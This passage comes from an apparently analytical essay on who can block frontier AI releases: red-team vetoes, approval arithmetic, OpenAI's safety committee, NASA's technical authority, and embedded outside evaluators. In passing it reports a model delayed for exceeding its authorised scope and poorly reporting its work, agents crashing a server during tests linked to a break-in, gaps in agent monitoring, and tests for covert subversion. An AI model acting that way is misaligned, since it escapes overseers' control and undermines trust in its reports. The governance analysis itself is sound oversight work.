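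The red team might instead be able to delay a release until a higher body rules on it. Its objection then moves the decision from the chief executive to the board or a committee. The effect depends on how quickly that body meets. If directors will join a call the next day, the delay hardly matters. If they meet only once a quarter, the chief executive may drop the release instead of waiting.

When a second signature is required, no model can be released without the red team's written approval. Under a veto, the model goes out if the red team runs out of time to object, whereas a missing signature stops the release. Scheduled US airline flights work this way. The captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign a flight release, and federal rules let them sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. The dispatcher works for the airline, so an employee can hold this power even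 where every cancellation costs the employer money.

### Red teams and the committees that read their findings

A developer can give the power to block or delay a release to the red team or to a committee that reads its findings. Suppose the red team recognises 80% of unsafe models. If it holds the veto, it can stop all of those. If a committee holds the veto, each finding has to reach the committee and convince it. If 90% of findings arrive intact and the committee acts on 70% of those, it stops only about half of all unsafe models. But the committee can also reject the red team's mistakes, and it hears from people who know the benefits of the release. The red team remains an adviser under this arrangement, although the committee it advises can stop the chief executive from releasing the model.

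No leading AI developer's published rules give its red team a veto. Executives make the release decision at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, although Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it in some cases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) specifies that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations, cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without waiting for it. A company might have an unpublished rule giving its red team more power, but this seems unlikely because it would have good reasons to advertise one.

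Some tests can block a model without anyone having to object. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that a model must go through before staff use it. Somebody still has to choose the tests, set the pass mark and decide what happens after a failure, and the overview does not identify who does. Red teamers who write the tests would have some power to block a model, but they would lose it if a manager could lower the pass mark.

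### Sah and Stiglitz on second approvals

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of choosing projects when evaluators make mistakes. In what they called a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one evaluator and then from a second. In a polyarchy, either evaluator can approve it alone.

Suppose each evaluator approves a good project with probability *p* and a bad one with a lower probability *q*, and the two err independently. The hierarchy approves a project only if both evaluators do, so it approves a good one with probability *p*² and a bad one with probability *q*². The polyarchy rejects a project only if both evaluators do, so it approves a good one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² and a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². If *p* is 90% and *q* is 30%, the hierarchy approves 81% of good projects and 9% of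 bad ones, while the polyarchy approves 99% of good projects and 51% of bad ones.

A red team whose approval the developer needs is the second evaluator in a hierarchy. Compared with a single evaluator, a hierarchy approves fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Which is better depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is. A hierarchy has the advantage when bad projects are common or very harmful.

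### A worked example

Suppose a developer considers 100 candidate models, of which 10 are unsafe. Acting alone, the decision-maker approves 95% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones, so on average he releases three unsafe models and blocks 4.5 safe ones.

The developer then gives a veto to a red team that judges independently of him and would approve 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. The red team passes 20% of the three unsafe models he would have released, so unsafe releases fall from 3 to 0.6. It also blocks 10% of the 85.5 safe models he would have released, which raises the number of wrongful blocks by 8.55, to about 13.

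| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker alone | 3 | 4.5 |
| Veto for an independent red team | 0.6 | 13.05 |
| Veto for a red team that passes 80% of the unsafe models he passes | 2.4 | 13.05 |

The independent red team's veto prevents 2.4 unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 8.55 safe ones. It is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe release costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs $50 million, for example, the threshold is about $178 million. The developer's estimate of the cost of an unsafe release should include harm to people outside the company, which it might otherwise leave out.

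Even when it is worth giving a red team a veto, most of its vetoes will look like mistakes. The red team blocks about 11 models that the decision-maker would have released, and nearly four in five of them are safe. Colleagues who count only those cases will conclude that the red team is bad at its job. The case for a veto also weakens quickly as unsafe models become rarer. If only one candidate in 100 were unsafe, an unsafe release would have to do about 39 times as much harm as a wrongful block to justify the veto.

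A delay can be better than a final veto. Suppose that a short delay costs $5 million, that all the safe models are released afterwards, and that the delay leads the decision-maker to drop or fix half of the unsafe models the red team objects to. It then prevents 1.2 unsafe releases and delays 8.55 safe ones, so it pays if an unsafe release costs more than about $36 million. For harms between $36 million and $178 million, only the delay is worthwhile. For a possible catastrophe, the final veto is better because it prevents twice as many unsafe releases.

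### Correlated errors

The red team in the last row of the table makes correlated errors: it tends to be wrong about the same models as the decision-maker. It passes 80% of the unsafe models that the decision-maker passes, so unsafe releases fall only from 3 to 2.4. If it still blocks as many safe models as before, the veto is worthwhile only if an unsafe release is at least about 14 times as bad as a wrongful block.

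This red team might look almost as good as the independent one if a developer tested both on a random set of unsafe models. If it stopped all seven of the unsafe models that the decision-maker would have stopped anyway, it would pass only 24% of unsafe models overall, compared with the independent team's 20%. To estimate what a veto is worth, a developer has to look at the models the decision-maker wrongly approved and count how many the red team would have stopped.

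By that measure, a less accurate team can be the better choice. Suppose another red team passes half of all unsafe models but only 10% of the unsafe models that the decision-maker passes, because it is good at finding the faults he overlooks. With a veto, it would reduce unsafe releases to 0.3, half as many as the independent team would allow.

The ratio of 14 may be too high, because people who share a decision-maker's blind spots probably share some of his unnecessary worries too. If the nine safe models the red team would block included all 4.5 that he blocks, its veto would add only 4.5 wrongful blocks. The ratio would then fall to 7.5, which is still more than twice the independent team's.

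A red team and a decision-maker can make the same errors because they share training and documents. Incentives can have the same effect, as the models of yes-men and collusion show. If the head of a red team sees a fault but signs off because her boss wants the launch, she has passed the same unsafe model he did. A veto gives the team's judgement more force but does not make it more likely to differ from the decision-maker's.

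### How people respond to a veto

The calculation treats reviewers as filters with fixed error rates, but people would change their behaviour once a red team had a veto.

If a red team had a veto, executives would care more about who ran it. Suppose they appoint a lenient head whose team approves 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. The veto then causes fewer than two extra wrongful blocks instead of 8.55, an improvement the product team will notice at once. It also lets through 1.8 unsafe models instead of 0.6, but that may take years to become apparent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so if that group had a veto, a chief executive could replace a strict member within a year. A board could make this harder by choosing the red team's head itself, for a long fixed term.

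Reviewers may soften their findings when those findings are binding on the company, which is one argument for giving red teams an advisory role instead. A reviewer with a veto must turn her doubts into a yes or a no, and may record only the reasons for her answer. Having each red teamer write down her risk estimate before anyone discusses whether to block would partly address this. The estimates would also let the board see when a team had approved a model despite serious doubts.

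The decision-maker may stop checking. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make each guard less careful because he relied on the others. With the independent red team, even a decision-maker who approved every model would release only two unsafe ones, compared with three when he decided alone. With the correlated red team, the benefit disappears if the share of unsafe models he approves rises from 30% to just 37.5%. Three unsafe models are then released again, and the veto only adds wrongful blocks. Requiring him to write his own assessment before he sees the red team's would help, because a careless one would be easier to spot.

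The hardest objection to answer is that competitors may release a similar model anyway. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the industry is a polyarchy even if each developer is a hierarchy, because a dangerous capability reaches the public if any one developer approves it. Suppose five developers each have an unsafe model with the same capability, and each has a 30% chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 83%. If one developer gives an independent red team a veto, its own chance falls to 6%, but the industry's falls only to 77%. If all five do, the industry's chance falls to 27%.

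Those figures measure only whether the capability becomes available somewhere, which makes a single developer's veto look nearly useless. But a developer's own release can harm people whatever its competitors do, for example if its model destroys a customer's files. The calculation also assumes that competitors act independently, whereas one developer's public refusal to release might make the others more cautious. The gap between 77% and 27% is also a reason to bind all developers at once, as proposals for government power to block releases would do.

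A developer has to decide in advance whether the red team may consider competitors, because otherwise the decision-maker can argue before every launch that blocking is pointless. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only after OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A red team with a veto could be responsible for checking those conditions.

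### Formal and real authority

A right to block a release is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often belongs to whoever has the information.

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the boss learns, he chooses. If only the subordinate learns, the boss approves her recommendation, provided that their interests are similar enough for him to trust it. Suppose a chief executive has a 30% chance of understanding an AI model's risks and the red team independently has an 80% chance. In 56% of cases, only the team understands the risks. If he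 trusts its recommendation, the team has real authority in those cases even though it can only advise.

The same reasoning applies to a red team that has a veto. If the team depends on the safeguards engineers to explain how the filters work, and has only an afternoon to read their account, it will probably approve what they recommend. The engineers then effectively make the decision, while the team's signature makes it look as though somebody has checked their work. For the veto to matter, the developer also has to give the team time, staff and access.

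In Aghion and Tirole's model, handing people formal authority also makes them put more effort into learning about a decision, because nobody can overrule them. This counts against the worry that a veto will make red teamers say less. A team that expects the chief executive to ignore it may stop looking for faults that are hard to find, and a veto would give it a reason to continue. The model's condition about similar interests also matters, because a chief executive who thinks the red team objects to everything will not follow its advice even when he has no information of his own. Such a team will have little influence unless it has formal power.

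### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The clearest case of blocking power at an AI developer is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When the board set it up in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an oversight committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had addressed their safety concerns.

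In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

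The chair can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. According to the Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the chair, who are not on the company's board. In an Associated Press interview republished by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

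It is harder to tell which grade of power this is. An approval right sounds like a required second signature, while a right to halt a release sounds like a veto. The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the agreements, describes a weaker power, in which the committee can review the chief executive's decision and the board may reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with newer laws, still refers readers to those older rules for details of how the company decides on deployment. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI can release a model while the committee is still considering it.

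The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

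Nobody has disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what it had found. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect its authority, or that it asks for delays only when executives would agree anyway. The delays caused by its questions are in some ways a better sign, because a committee that asks for missing data before it decides gets the information it needs to use its formal power.

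Its capacity to do this is limited. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and all its members were part-time. It therefore appears to rely on the company's employees to tell it what might be wrong with the company's models. The coalition also noted that, as of its September report, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors who have helped set a company's strategy may find it hard to judge a launch independently.

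Later that month the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second separate director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government, so he is better able than most directors to question a risk assessment without help from staff. He may share some of OpenAI researchers' assumptions from his years there, but he left long before the current models existed.

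The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different limitation, that a committee can use its veto only if it knows about the problem. The models were still being tested, so no release decision had come up. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models' agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have intervened, but it is unclear whether anyone told it about the earlier warnings.

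Two months later, OpenAI delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that the delay was due to concerns from the company's own researchers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it told users about its work. Jain described a trade-off, because the model was less inclined than earlier ones to give up when a task became difficult.

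OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision or whether the committee took part. If executives acted on the researchers' advice, the case shows that staff without a veto can sometimes stop a release. But the advice was unusually easy to accept at that time, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and its announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass to advance to each new stage. It does not specify whether the Safety Advisory Group will review a given decision or whether the committee will oversee it.

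### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

A company can release a model without getting a required approval. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve OpenAI's most capable models before the companies deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it.

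The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had approved the test only afterwards.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the India test at the Musk trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model did not present a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, so they presumably expected her testimony to hurt OpenAI. Under questioning from the other side, she agreed that in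 her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company. Her account of the test is credible mainly because Microsoft had already confirmed the central fact.

Nobody had asked the board to judge the model. The people who ran the trial may not have thought of a small test in one country as a release, and Microsoft evidently had a copy of the model that it could use without the board's permission. The journalist Keach Hagey describes a related problem in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. According to Hagey, he told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when one director, Helen Toner, asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

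Both problems have fairly simple remedies. The rules can define a release as any use by people outside the team that built the model, so that a trial in India would count. The system that puts models on servers can block a new one until it has received both approvals, just as a bank's software can block a large payment until a second person authorises it. The board can read the approvals itself. These measures would make it much harder to skip the review by accident or misreport its result, though they would not improve anybody's judgement.

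### NASA's technical authority

NASA has longer experience of giving engineers power over a launch. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven, because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled and could waive its own technical requirements, and was also responsible for cost and schedule. The safety staff meant to check the programme depended on it for money.

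In August 2003 the investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements, be the only body that could grant waivers, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Its power to block would cover decisions made long before launch day. For example, a programme manager under pressure would no longer be able to waive a requirement about foam and then present the shuttle as compliant.

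NASA put a version into effect in 2005. Its chief engineer gave named senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, authority over particular systems. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator that year, the agency soon moved most of this authority to the engineering organisations at its field centres. The engineers there still have separate funding and report separately from the programme managers, but they work much closer to the projects they check. The change probably gave them better information but also made them more likely to share their colleagues' assumptions.

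In June 2006, at the review before the second shuttle flight after the accident, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam on part of the fuel tank might still come loose. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, so the risk was mainly to the vehicle and the programme, and that delay would put pressure on later flights. Because the crew could shelter there, the two men did not press their objections further, but they kept them on the record. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

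The safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, but the episode shows that reviewers' power to block a decision depends on who is making it. Scolese and O'Connor could stop a programme manager, but they could only advise Griffin, the administrator. Griffin still had to overrule them openly and give his reasons, so everyone could see which risk he was accepting. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, engineers who wanted images of the damaged wing failed to get them, and the dispute never reached the administrator.

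Under NASA's later rules, a technical authority must formally concur in decisions that leave a risk to safety or to the mission's success. A disagreement goes up both chains of command, to the administrator if necessary. The project manager may proceed at his own risk while the dispute is unresolved, but must inform the next level up. This prevents an engineer from halting a project merely by refusing to agree, but it also lets work continue until reversing it becomes expensive. A dispute over publishing an AI model's weights would have to end before the release, because the company cannot recall them afterward.

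When people's lives are at stake, NASA's rules also require the consent of those taking the risk, or of someone who represents them. Astronauts are few and well informed, so the agency can ask them. An AI developer cannot ask everyone its model might harm, but its board could require a second signature from someone whose only duty is to those people.

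## Combining an employed red team with outside evaluators

No leading AI developer requires anyone to approve a release on behalf of the people its model might harm. Outside evaluators come closest to filling that role, because they don't work for the company and can usually tell the public something about what they found. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let some evaluators work on site, where they can see more of the evidence the companies' own red teams see.

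### What outsiders add

An employed red teamer knows what she reported, but she may never learn what happened to it. Her memo can pass through a summary, a meeting and a rewrite before a director reads one sentence about it. An outside evaluator who has both the memo and the final risk report can compare them, and she doesn't have to read everything. Suppose a red team writes 40 findings in a quarter and managers weaken four of them. If the evaluator checks ten findings at random, she has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. If she checks 20, the chance is 95%.

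This comparison takes less expertise than finding the faults, so it suits outsiders who know the models less well than employees do. But the developer has to share the memos, as Anthropic did when it gave METR its internal team's draft review.

Employees usually need permission to publish what they find, but an outside evaluator with a right to publish can still warn customers and regulators when executives ignore a problem. Staff may also find it easier to talk to an evaluator in the same office than to file a complaint, if the company has made clear that they are allowed to. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. After the dismissals at OpenAI, employees elsewhere have reason to want such permission in writing.

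An outside check can also deter people from softening a finding. A manager may hesitate to ask a red teamer to call a fault minor if an evaluator might read the first draft. The red teamer can remind him of this, which is less awkward than accusing him of hiding something. But the evaluator must have access to the drafts, because the finished report may not show what the manager changed.

Outside evaluators also find faults themselves. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in the summer of 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found gaps in it.

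An employed red team can make outside evaluators more productive because it knows which records exist. When METR and Redwood investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. A red teamer who had worked with those transcripts could have told them on the first day what was missing.

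### What outsiders cost

Developers worry most that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One person told Reuters in October that the measures under discussion included having company staff watch embedded evaluators and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But employees may say less to an evaluator who is being watched, and the ban would shrink an already small pool of experts.

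Anthropic has bound METR's embedded team with confidentiality agreements and separated it from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees, according to Clubic. This makes leaks less likely, but it also keeps the team from asking most of its colleagues to check its reasoning.

Outside evaluators also take up employees' time, often the time of people who would otherwise be testing models. If six evaluators each need two hours of explanation a day, that takes 60 hours of staff time a week, or one and a half full-time jobs. A large developer can easily spare that, but if all the questions go to a red team of five, the team loses 30% of its working hours.

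Evaluators and red teams hire from the same small group of people. An evaluator that recruits a developer's best red teamer gains her knowledge of the company, but the hire doesn't add to the number of skilled people. This shortage already affects outside reviews. METR and Redwood had so much material to review after the Hugging Face break-in that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

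Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, and this drawback most directly weakens the case for using them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers control the access evaluators need and so have leverage over what evaluators report. In their report on the break-in, METR and Redwood disclosed that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but they stood by their findings (METR, 2026). They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting.

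An outside evaluator may soften a finding to be invited back, much as an employee may soften one because their bonus depends on the launch. This difference in motive helps when a fault would delay the launch without embarrassing anyone, because the evaluator is under less pressure than the employee and more likely to report it plainly. Both might hesitate to report a fault that would humiliate the company.

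### The dispute over publication

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Amodei also wrote that they should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

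In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

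The sources were anonymous, but neither company flatly denied their account, and Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted a right of approval in some cases. OpenAI's terms for the summer monitoring test were also stricter than the standard practice it described. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected more openness in future.

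A right to approve a report gives a company much more power than a right to redact it, because the company can block the entire report for any reason. Redaction only lets the company remove particular facts, but those facts may be the evidence for the report's conclusion.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced the terms for METR and described three tiers of access for outside evaluators (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

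| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, desks, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic is cautious about sharing architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

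Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it removed. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. The terms for Accenture, which is also in business with Anthropic, were still under discussion in October.

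Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot send its examiners away, because they work for the government.

An evaluator can control its conclusions and still be unable to publish much of the evidence for them. In November, a separate METR assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

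Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. This is plausible, but a company protecting its commercial advantage would say the same, and McCandlish also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason. Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, so METR's personal ties to AI company staff matter more.

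A second evaluator could read the same material and report whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already has a similar requirement. Outside reviewers of a risk report must evaluate its redactions, including whether any hide something material to the reviewers' disagreements with the company.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, which have different tasks and terms.

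| Assessor | Task | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Publishes independently, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |
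| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR and OpenAI have also agreed provisionally on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

Apollo's task is the closest to attacking an argument. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An employed red team might test the same claims. Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, so it could miss a danger outside that scope. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons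 of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It accepts no fee, although OpenAI pays for the computing.

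Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The restriction on internal models is serious because the decision to let staff use a model often comes months before the public launch. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, customers would not learn of it from the published report. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the complete version.

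Critics responded within days that the programme fell short of Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained of narrow scopes and noted that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes a rule that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any unapproved employee who approaches them. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

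OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors already have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under a White House accord, but those commitments are vaguer than Altman's promise.

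Some of the critics have their own disputes with OpenAI, including the three researchers it dismissed and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing the company. But the main criticism does not depend on trusting them, because Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The programme does not keep the September promise, but it may still produce useful findings, since METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring under a short and limited arrangement.

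### Outside review and the release decision

Neither company has published terms that let an outside evaluator delay a release. The evaluators can influence a decision only by informing the people who make it, and much of their work arrives too late for that.

Anthropic's executives normally approve a risk report before sending it to the board, and they see any outside feedback available when they decide. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive up to 37 days after the board receives it, and even longer after the executives approve it. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's review and may require this in future.

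Full outside review is also optional for most reports. The policy requires it only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, about 16 weeks after the July 15 date of the models it covers. In it, METR concluded that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe was low. Late reviews can still improve the next decision. In May, for example, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public February report along the lines the two had discussed.

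METR's embedded team can see problems as they arise and warn the executives before a launch, without waiting for a risk report. If the executives go ahead anyway, the team can publish its objection, but only after it has written the report and Anthropic has checked it for redactions.

OpenAI's older form of outside testing fits the release timetable better. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of some models before launch. For GPT-5, they tested, among other things, the model's ability to plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and deceive its overseers. The results supplement OpenAI's own tests under its safety framework, and OpenAI's leadership still makes the release decision.

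The new embedded assessments focus on training and internal use rather than on a particular launch. Transluce's work has the clearest route to a body that can stop a launch, because the Safety and Security Committee will receive its unredacted findings. Transluce must first raise disputes about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, but it can then escalate them to executives and the committee. A second assessment, planned for early 2027, is meant to cover how OpenAI's test results affect its release decisions.

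Some outside work is not connected to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies were misaligned. Nobody was under pressure to keep a launch date, and METR could assess four developers in the same period, which no employed red team can do. But a company could have approved a new model the week after the assessment ended, without METR having assessed it.

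Developers could close most of the gap with little delay by giving outsiders the draft on the same day as internal reviewers. If the internal review takes three weeks and the outsiders need 30 days, this delays the decision by only nine days. Developers would also have to promise to wait for the outsiders' comments, up to a deadline so that a slow reviewer could not hold up the release indefinitely.

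### What laws and pledges require

The European Union has the most specific rules on outside evaluation. Developers can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could cause large-scale harm, in addition to testing it themselves. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account.

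The code also divides responsibility inside the company much like the three lines model. Some people own the risks, others support and monitor that work, and someone, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board or another independent body that it is adequate. A red team could do the monitoring or help with the assurance, but the code does not require it to have a veto. Charnock and colleagues note that the code calls for outsiders to have "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

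Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The experts could therefore contribute to a decision that the developer cannot overrule. However, they would only advise, and the Commission would normally act on a model already on the market.

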